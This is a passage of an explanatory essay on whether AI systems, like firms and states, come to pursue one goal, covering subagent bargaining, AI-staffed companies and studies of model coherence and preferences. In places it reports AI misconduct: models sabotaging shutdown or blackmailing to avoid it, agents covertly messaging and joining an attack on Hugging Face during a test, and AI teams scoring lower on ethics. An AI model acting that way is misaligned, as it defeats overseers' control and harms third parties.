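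Wentworth came to think that the argument was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, illustrates the problem with two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these choices, because anchovy would have to be exactly as good as both mushroom and pepperoni, and pepperoni is better than mushroom.

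A contract can make both friends better off. Suppose that over many evenings they get 30 offers to replace mushroom with anchovy and 60 to replace anchovy with pepperoni. If John promises to accept all 30 anchovy offers, he loses 30 units of utility and David gains 60. If David promised to accept all 60 pepperoni offers in return, he would lose his 60-unit gain and John would end up 90 ahead. So they toss a coin in advance, and David has to accept the pepperoni offers only if it comes up heads. On average, the friends then make 30 swaps of each kind. They eat anchovy as often as before, 30 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each friend gains 30 units. Wentworth and his colleague conclude that subagents have an incentive to sign such contracts until the whole committee behaves like one utility maximizer.

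They acknowledge that the argument assumes the friends have the same beliefs about future offers and that the bargaining doesn't break down. They also point out that if real markets lack a single objective, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. This is a fair challenge to economists, who could reply that the arranger would have to overcome incomplete contracts and hidden information before collecting a fee.

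The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. An agent that plans ahead can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. It only has to reject any series of trades if another available series is better for one subagent and worse for none. If the friends have mushroom and know they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they should accept at least the first offer. They will then never end up with mushroom, even though they still have no fixed preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth replied that an agent seldom knows which trades it will be able to make later. Another commenter noted that each choice the agent makes under Thornley's rule commits it a little further, so it would gradually acquire complete preferences anyway. Thornley accepted this but thought the process might take a very long time or never finish.

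### Bargaining over who decides

The AI researcher Richard Ngo favors the coalition view. His idea, coalitional agency, is that agents consist of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete, and that firms, countries and minds may all work this way. He thinks that maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities is often a bad deal for them. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally, maximizing the sum gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If their weights are equal, every division of the cake has the same value to the merged agent, so even a tiny change can give Bob's share to Alice.

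Critics replied that this can still be a good bargain. Alice and Bob could agree to give the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply. If each has an even chance of being that person, each expects more cake than under an equal split. Ngo answered that both would then have a reason to lie about how much they cost to supply, and that whoever learned he would get nothing would want to break the deal. Another critic observed that two merging agents should want an arrangement that neither can improve on without hurting the other, and that such an arrangement amounts to maximizing some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo's answer, which resembles Acemoglu's, was that fully consistent decisions may require one party to hold all the power while promising to respect the other's interests, and the other has little reason to trust that promise. Democracies put up with wasteful competition between political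 parties for much the same reason.

Ngo therefore expects members to bargain over how to make decisions rather than over a single objective. One person might cut the cake and the other choose a piece, or each might control one kind of decision. This fits how firms work better than a negotiated utility function does. He also thinks that parties merge more easily if their goals are simple and easy to see. Companies can combine because each can state its interest as shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries, such as those that became Spain, because the royal family's interests stood in for everyone else's.

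*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) examines when every member of a group gains by joining. Its agents are probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A group combines its members by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The two business partners who bet against each other end up with the same formula.

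Suppose one subagent gives a probability of 90 percent to staying home, 8 percent to the cinema and 2 percent to the theater, while another swaps the figures for the cinema and the theater. With equal weights, the group gives 91.8 percent to staying home and 4.1 percent to each outing. Each subagent's average utility rises from about −0.375 alone to about −0.360 in the group, because the group is even more likely than either subagent to do what they agree on. If they agreed less, each giving 60 percent to staying home, 35 percent to its preferred outing and 5 percent to the other, each would do worse in the group than alone.

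Lee and colleagues proved that with only two outcomes, no group can leave some members better off and none worse off. The group's probability always lies between its members' probabilities, so a member who gives the shared favorite a higher probability than the group does is worse off. Averaging the members' probabilities also fails, for any number of outcomes. Some sets of agents cannot all gain, whatever weights the group gives them. Even when an agent gains from joining a group, one of its subagents can lose, just as a merger can benefit a company but harm one of its departments.

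These are theorems about probability distributions, and Lee and colleagues caution that the parts in them need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model. Their standard for a successful coalition is also strict, whereas a department may stay in a company that serves its aims badly because leaving would be worse.

For Jan Kulveit, a group counts as an agent if treating it as one helps predict what it does. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he calls for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents, such as corporations and their departments. A reviewer of the essay gave an example of a pair without a shared goal. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss a coin. Each may have a good reason to do so, since a predictable player loses a guessing game. But the pair produces all four combinations of heads and tails equally often. Under any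 shared goal, that mixture is at most as good as the best of the four, so the pair has no goal of its own, even though each player does.

### Four conditions

A group with a dictator can act as one maximizer without meeting any special conditions, provided that the dictator is consistent and the others obey. Without one, it can come close if it meets these four, which the parts of a single mind might find easier or harder to meet than the members of a firm:

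- The members can enforce their bargains. The price they set between their aims has to survive a change of circumstances, and it has to bind whoever holds power at the time.
- They share beliefs about what will happen, or can bet on their disagreements in a way that leaves the group with one set of probabilities.
- The membership is stable. If the bolder of Wilson's two partners sold her share to someone as cautious as the other, the partnership's tolerance for risk would fall from $4 million to $2 million, and it would refuse the deal that it had just accepted.
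- Their time preferences are compatible. If they discount the future differently, they need to be able to borrow and lend, or the less patient members have to accept a shrinking say in what the group does.

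## How do trained AI systems differ from organizations?

Groups of people rarely meet the four conditions for acting as one maximizer, because their members leave, disagree about probabilities and break promises. The parts of an AI system might meet them more easily, depending on which parts are meant. A developer can run thousands of copies of one trained network, and these copies resemble a firm's employees. Each copy may contain several aims, such as the shards described by shard theory, which are more like departments. Something that makes the copies agree may do nothing to unify the aims inside each one.

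### Yudkowsky's comparison

Yudkowsky thinks corporations are a poor guide to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he grants that Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because many people can share the work. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than enter its strongest player. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, so companies are usually less shrewd than their smartest employee.

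He also thinks that the people in a corporation limit what it will do. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their staff would balk at a plan to turn everything, including themselves, into paperclips. Executives give up profits because they fear prosecution, and no employee will do literally anything to keep the company alive. An executive who had a rival murdered would bear the legal risk himself, while other people got much of the benefit.

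This protection works best against plans that would hurt the members themselves. The officials who competed to please Hitler, for example, did not hesitate to harm others. An AI workforce would lack even this limited protection unless its developers trained something similar into it.

Yudkowsky contrasts corporations with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could think much faster than people, improve its own algorithms, work as one large mind instead of many small ones, and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Most of these advantages make it more capable, but a fast thinker can still have several goals. The cooperation between copies is the most relevant to whether an AI would pursue a single goal. The paperclip maximizer has one goal by definition, so the comparison isn't evidence that real AI systems will have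 only one.

### A company staffed by copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, observed that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each keeps secrets from the other. Merging avoids some of these difficulties but makes the principal-agent problem worse. Dai thought merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, since two AI systems could create a third to replace them. He later suggested, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that they could do this by combining their utility functions.

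Dai's argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* doesn't require AI systems to have utility functions. Companies stop growing, he says, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Much of this cost arises because people want different things, so firms have to audit managers, staff hide information and both sides miss good deals. If every worker were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive intended, nearly all of these costs would disappear. For example, the company that split its budget to placate the head of furniture could give all $40 million to electronics and earn an extra $1.2 million a year. Dai expected some countries to go further and put their whole economies under one AI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and to outcompete countries that refused.

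In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, though he was only 25 percent sure that his account was roughly right. The copies could review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation, and a central copy would absorb what they all learned. Employees would no longer pursue their own aims at Google's expense, and the company could run much more like the product of a single mind.

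But copying a mind copies all of its aims. Jensen and Meckling's founder wanted both profit and a grand office, and 10,000 copies of her running a company would want both too. If she was consistent about how much profit she would give up for the office, the copies would agree on that trade-off, which would make them more unified than a staff of different people.

Identical copies can also come into conflict. If each copy's goal is to get credit for its own project, the copies will compete for credit. Different instructions can divide them too. Suppose the umbrella company replaces both its managers with copies of one model, then tells one copy to keep the shops supplied and the other to keep production costs down. If each copy's main goal is its own assignment, the copies will have the same conflict the managers had.

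Even if workers are loyal, the person they serve may not share anyone else's aims. Patel expects a worse principal-agent problem between AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and outside shareholders, who would know as little as they do now. A ruler whose soldiers and tax collectors were all loyal AI systems might need no winning coalition. He could then keep even the tenth of the budget that the ruler in the earlier example had to spend on supporters, and nobody could make him adopt their goals in exchange for support.

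### Same values, poor coordination

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would solve as much as Dai thinks. He wrote in an online discussion that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Dai asked what else hinders coordination, and later said he had found no list of such obstacles.

Hanson's earlier essay *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* gives four reasons, taken from the economist Oliver Williamson, that large firms lose efficiency. Employees often have trouble seeing the purpose of what the company does, senior managers are less accountable to their staff and to shareholders, large bonuses are hard to pay without causing trouble, and information gets distorted as it passes between layers of management. If all workers shared the chief executive's aims, the problems of accountability and pay would largely be solved, but workers could still misunderstand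 the plan or receive a distorted version of it.

Someone who had worked in large companies told Dai something similar. He had not felt at odds with his employers, but their plans were too large and complex to understand. Dai answered that a company of loyal workers could run its divisions like separate firms, with the chief executive stepping in only when coordination would clearly be worthwhile. Hanson asks in his essay why big companies don't already do this. He finds it most plausible that they could but their chief executives won't, because a boss who leaves the divisions alone has a weaker claim to high pay. That explanation involves a conflict of aims, so it supports Dai more than Hanson.

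*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* describes a problem that loyalty does not solve. People who make doilies know that somebody wants to buy them, but not who. The essay also argues that cheaper communication makes coordination more of a bottleneck, because people start trying to work with many more strangers. Loyalty also did not settle the dispute between Nathan and Somervell, who wanted the same victory but disagreed about how much steel the country could turn into weapons, and two copies of Somervell would have made the same mistake.

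Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model the difference between being good at tasks and being good at coordinating. In their worked example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

*L · e<sup>1.75m/(1+m)</sup> · (1 + m)<sup>y−1</sup>*

Here *L* is the workers' competence and *y* is their ability to coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When *y* is below 1, the last term is the growing loss from dealing with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest at

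*m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1*

If AI systems coordinated as well as the example's average human (*y* = 0.78), their teams would work best with about 7 members. The best size rises to about 43 at *y* = 0.96 and 174 at 0.99, and at 1 or above, a larger team always produces more per member. The second formula does not include competence, so AI workers could become ten times better at every task and still work best in teams of about 7 if *y* stayed at 0.78.

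It is unclear whether AI systems will get past 1. Copies of a model can pass each other an entire codebase or a complete record of their work, which people cannot do. But Imas and colleagues cite research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information or did not check their work properly. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who credits coordination between agents with less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs.

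An incident in July 2026 shows that copies can coordinate in large numbers and still be wrong. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents shared false beliefs about how the test would be scored.

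Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that copies of an AI model may make correlated mistakes, which do not cancel out. If three people check a design independently and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw, all three will miss it once in a thousand. Three copies of one model with the same individual error rate may all miss it once in ten. Shared beliefs help a group act as one agent, but they also make it less likely that anyone will notice an error.

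### Could one AI know enough to run everything?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI weakens Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, because it can record knowledge that only the person on the spot used to have and can process far more information than a human head office could.

In their model, headquarters and *N* local managers decide who should own the assets, such as a chain's cafés. Central ownership lets headquarters coordinate the cafés, but a manager who owns her café has more reason to invest effort in it. Suppose coordination makes that effort *λ* times as productive, a manager without headquarters can achieve a fraction *α* of what the two achieve together, and headquarters can handle *K* cafés at once. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be better when

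*λ > (N/K) · [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]*

With ten cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only five of them needs coordination to make effort about 2.5 times as productive. If AI lets it handle all ten, 1.25 times is enough.

As an early example of computers centralizing decisions, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose computer system in the 1980s told each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. But *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites evidence of information technology moving decisions away from the center, and a model in which cheaper communication produces flatter organizations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions would stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, because a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and no set of instructions covers everything that might happen.

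Their argument is about who makes decisions, but a central decision-maker can still have several aims. Stalin got his way on every matter and still traded off military power against his own security. A better-informed planner could locate every ton of copper and estimate how much it would add to military strength, but would still have to decide how many houses or lives that strength was worth.

### Parts that can't quit

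The most important difference between a single network and a firm may be training. A network's behavior depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly scores that behavior and adjusts the weights to raise the score. No company can directly adjust what its managers want. Suppose training scored an AI on the umbrella company's yearly profit. Switching back and forth between fast delivery and low costs wastes $20,000, so training would tend to weaken whatever produced the switching. This would not require bargaining with the parts of the network that favored speed.

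In Cyert and March's account, a firm acquires many of its goals by making promises to people whose cooperation it needs. The parts of a neural network can't resign or ask for a research budget, and for now neither can copies of a model. Hadfield and Koh add that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI's rewards so that it doesn't want to shirk.

Developers can't be sure that a trained AI will have the values they want. Hadfield and Koh compare rewards to incomplete contracts, because no designer can specify the right behavior for every situation. They conclude that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimizing. They also mention experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. An AI that could reliably resist retraining would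 have some bargaining power.

### Why several aims might last

Training can resolve a conflict between aims only if the conflict affects the score. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers train a language model in layers. The model first learns to predict the next word of a text. It may then learn to give answers that human raters prefer or that fit a set of principles, and to earn rewards on particular tasks. Developers can add the scores from these layers into a weighted sum, so the training process may have a single objective, but the trained network need not have one.

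A model might spend half its training on programming problems, scored by the number of tests its code passes, and half on conversations, scored by a politeness rating. It never has to give up a passed test for a better rating, so training gives it no reason to learn how to weigh one against the other. If a user later wants praise for code that doesn't work, the model's response will depend on how the two sets of habits happen to generalize. Training on long projects with one overall score would include more such conflicts, so it should do more to unify the model's aims.

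The parts of a network may also be too simple to negotiate. Wentworth's two friends could both gain from a contract over pizza, but they had to predict 90 future offers and keep a promise that depended on a coin toss. A learned habit of adding a warning to medical advice can't do either. Udell modeled shards as negotiators only once they had become sophisticated, so the argument that subagents will bargain their way to one goal is weakest for simple shards. But simple shards also can't resist being merged, and further training could remove them. A capable model might also notice a conflict between its shards and decide how to settle it.

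Developers also deliberately train their systems to have several values, such as being helpful, being honest and refusing to help anyone build a weapon. A developer is a coalition whose lawyers, salespeople and safety researchers may each want something different from the model. The people who decide how to train the model can therefore bargain with each other, even though its copies do not. Training a system on several principles should have more effect than listing several goals in a shareholder letter, because training changes the system's behavior directly.

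### Exact copies and selection

In Price's equation, selection accumulates only if successors resemble their predecessors. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI company could copy its staff exactly, including the skills that employees use but can't describe. This would remove much of Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that corporations hardly evolve.

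However, copies are exact only while the weights stay the same. Training a new version changes the weights, so the new version may inherit only some of the old one's aims. A company that copied its best AI team a thousand times would also copy whatever luck had contributed to the team's results.

Better copying also doesn't determine what selection favors. Patel expects profits and losses to keep deciding which firms succeed. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't tell ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and people end up with nothing to consume. The machines converge on one kind of behavior whether each has one aim or many.

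### Which findings carry over?

| Feature | Organizations | AI systems | Effect on unity | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Members differ | Copies share the same weights | Toward unity between copies, but not inside each one | Fairly sure |
| Internal communication | Slow, and loses detail | Fast, and can pass on complete records | Toward unity | Unsure; AI teams still coordinate badly |
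| Quitting and bargaining | Members can leave or ask for more | Copies and parts can't | Toward unity | Fairly sure, unless systems learn to resist retraining |
| Changing values | Mostly by pay, persuasion or dismissal | By training | Toward whatever training rewards | Fairly sure that values change, less sure how |
| One training process | No equivalent | Adjusts the whole network | Toward unity where aims conflict during training | Unsure |
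| Copying across versions | New firms resemble old ones only loosely | Exact until further training | Strengthens selection, in either direction | Sure about copying, unsure about direction |
| Many tasks and rewards | Departments have their own targets | Tasks have their own scores | Toward several aims | Moderately sure |
| Simple parts | Members can negotiate | Shards may be unable to | Toward several aims, until training changes them | Unsure |
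| Several values on purpose | Often stated, seldom paid for | Trained in | Toward several aims | Sure that developers try, unsure that it lasts |

Findings that depend on people's power to leave, shirk or rebel against an organization apply least well to AI systems. A company staffed by AI would not need slack to keep its workers from resigning, and it could have a weaker principal-agent problem among them. Its workers would not drift toward keeping the company alive to protect their own jobs, as Michels found party officials did. Soviet managers held back output because they feared a higher target the next year, and an AI would do this only if training had given it a stake in that target.

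Findings about goals themselves apply better to AI systems. The aim of winning the war did not determine how many tanks a ship was worth, and it would not determine this for a machine either. A bus company can become more efficient without all its departments placing the same value on an hour of delay, so better performance is weak evidence of a single goal in AI systems too.

Goal displacement also applies to trained AI systems, but in a different form. Hospital staff hit their waiting-time targets without coming to value them, because the targets changed only their incentives. Training on a flawed measure changes the AI itself, so it might come to value the measure.

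It is harder to tell whether AI systems would have as much difficulty enforcing bargains as people do. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two players each submit a program to play a game in which both do well if they cooperate but either can gain by cheating. If each program cooperates only with an identical program and otherwise cheats, neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Submitting such a program lets a player make a binding promise, which Acemoglu's ruler could not make to the salt merchants. But this works because the programs are short enough to check, whereas even the developers of a large neural network can't read its intentions from its weights. Two different AI systems might therefore have as much trouble trusting each other as the ruler and the merchants did.

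## Do measurements of AI systems show the same pattern as organizations?

Theory doesn't settle whether training unifies an AI system's aims, so researchers have begun to measure how coherent AI systems are. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein described one of the first attempts in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He suspected that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently, and he tested this with a small survey that put AI systems and organizations on the same scale.

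### Ranking companies, crows and chatbots

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence, with one person both listing and sorting. The raters did not know his hypothesis, and each judged only one quality. He asked the coherence raters how well each entity's behavior fit the pursuit of a single fixed utility function or a consistent set of goals, and to what degree it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

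Within each category (living creatures, organizations and AI models), entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures of similar estimated intelligence. Comparisons between categories are less reliable. At least one rater ranked every organization above every individual person for intelligence, because organizations consist of people and the rater had no other way to compare them.

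The raters largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings often differed sharply. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and thought the disagreement should make people suspicious of what it had measured. His question combined several qualities that don't always occur together. A startup may want only growth and still undermine itself through carelessness, so one rater could call it coherent and another incoherent.

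One reader of the survey pointed out that the list of organizations might also have produced the pattern by itself. People asked to name institutions think of notable ones, which may be notable because they are clever or because they are coherent. In a group of 100 organizations where the two qualities are unrelated, 25 might be both clever and coherent, 25 only clever, 25 only coherent, and 25 neither. If the last 25 never become well known, the list will contain 50 clever organizations, half of them coherent, and 25 others, all of them coherent. Clever organizations will then look less coherent than the rest, although cleverness has no effect on coherence. This objection is weaker for animals, which can become familiar without either quality.

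Raters may also have confused coherence with simplicity. An oak tree can seem coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. But an oak that needed water would not pull a lever to release it, so it hardly pursues goals in the sense that matters for arguments about AI. Google does far more things today than it did with ten employees, and an outsider who can't follow most of them may mistake the variety for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people might similarly judge clever entities incoherent because they don't understand the entities' plans.

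Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people should worry less about a superintelligent AI pursuing the wrong goal. Gwern Branwen objected that even if people are less coherent than amoebas, they kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink. Sohl-Dickstein had allowed that an entity's effective capability might be roughly its total capability times the fraction it uses coherently. If so, an entity with a capability of 10 that uses 80 percent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that uses 40 percent has 40. These points are a good reason not to infer safety from incoherence, but they give no reason to doubt that smarter entities are less coherent, because an agent with many conflicting goals can still be dangerous.

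### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They gave an AI model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter.

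Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that always answers B has an error-incoherence of 0. Another model answers A, A, B and C on four attempts. The squared-error version of the measure counts a wrong answer as an error of 2 and a right one as 0, so this model's average error is 1. Its average answer puts half its weight on A and a quarter each on B and C, which gives a squared bias of 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The other 0.625 is variance, so the model's error-incoherence is 62.5 percent.

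Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks including science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared a model's answers to the same question. The answers that took longer than usual varied more than the quicker ones, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

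The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but, if anything, more scattered on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the right target sooner than how to reach it reliably. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

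A critic argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure reveals little about goals. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its squared bias is one in a million, its error-incoherence is 99.9 percent, but it makes almost no errors and could be very good at pursuing a harmful goal. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The critic also argued that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger. For example, larger models in the Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. A member of the paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The term "error-incoherence" comes from a revised version of the paper.

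The critic is right about goals. The department store that Cyert and March studied made forecasts that were too low year after year because its managers wanted to avoid blame. That error is almost pure bias, so the store would look coherent on this measure, even though the error arose from a conflict between the managers' aims and the store's. A chess player who wants only to win but blunders in a different way each game would look incoherent. The tasks also had a right, or at least a preferred, answer, so the models never had to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another. The result about long tasks is more useful, because an AI whose behavior drifts as a task goes on will have trouble carrying out any long plan, whether it has one goal or several.

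### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The best evidence that AI systems become more unified as they improve comes from asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, then looked for a set of utilities that would account for all the choices.

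Their method allows for some noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a spread *σ<sub>x</sub>*, and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

*Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))*

where *Φ* converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 92 percent of the time.

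In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a circle like the one the three directors faced, compared with a quarter if choices were random. A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models, and larger models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

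Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train the models on much of the same text. If so, the similarity is closer to companies copying the same industry leaders than to separate agents discovering that one goal works best.

These results favor unification, but they come from one kind of question. Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models more severely.

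Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, so a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a given outcome and unrelated alternative only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, if it chose one version in 12 of 20 trials, it had to choose every better version at least 12 times.

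The 16 model setups passed 59.5 percent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, passed 80.1 percent. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare the versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. The models could therefore identify the better version, but their choices often didn't reflect this when they compared the versions with something else.

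Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a drop from 10 choices to 9 counts as a failure. The models did well by a looser standard, as a curve that never falls fitted their choices closely, with an average *R²* of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. So the models' choices mostly changed in the expected direction, but their preferences were not consistent in detail.

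Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' choices more consistent, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more scattered errors. These findings can both be true, because the scatter in their study rose when a model happened to think for longer than it usually did about the same question. Allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced the scatter for every model except Sonnet 4.

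### Different jobs, different prices

An AI model may trade one good thing for another at rates that are consistent within one job but different in another, much as a firm's departments do. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having five models choose between outcomes in five contexts. In one context the models were asked directly, and in the others they had to make the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

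The models' broad priorities hardly changed from one context to another. Their rankings of 50 outcomes in different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, and rankings of extreme world events, such as nuclear war, were the most stable. But on average, 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The exchange rates between outcomes varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. The umbrella company's price for a day of delay varied by a factor of three between April and October.

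Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to context. Its median exchange rate varied by a factor of 3.68, compared with 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. When writing a school essay, Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

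Some of this variation must be noise, because the highest of five estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate never changes. But context mattered more than noise in a related experiment, in which the models ranked countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a significant difference in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for rewording the question and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the model's output. A harder problem is that a model writing a Reddit post may be guessing what its user would want to say, just as an employee can write a speech for the company president without changing her own values. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of guessing from a change in the model's values.

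Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models could be motivated to do good work by promising them outcomes they had rated highly. Urging the models directly to do well could change the quality of their work. The paper concludes that consistent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences act as incentives or affect behavior elsewhere. Companies show a similar gap when they announce social goals to shareholders but pay executives almost entirely for financial results.

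The preference studies show much the same pattern as firms and states. Larger models, like governments in a crisis, are consistent about the most important things, such as avoiding a nuclear war, but their finer trade-offs depend on the job they are doing. One difference is that Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency rose with scale across a wide range of models, and no comparable finding exists for organizations. The two later studies weaken this finding for the most recent models, but neither covers many generations. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

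### What happens when copies work together?

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of identical models pursues the same goals as a single copy. They gave 12 tasks both to a single AI agent and to an organization whose members all ran on the same model but had different roles.

In ten tasks, AI agents acting as a consultancy's managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. These tasks came from cases in which American regulators had penalized companies. One client, a regional bank, wanted to increase its market presence and profits, an aim that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a team of AI programmers built software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract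 more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

An AI grader scored the consultancy's proposals for business value and how well they followed Anthropic's published ethical principles for its Claude models. For the programs, Shen and colleagues counted views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis. All scores ran from 0 to 1. The table gives the organization's score minus the single agent's, with estimates for two versions of Claude.

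| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

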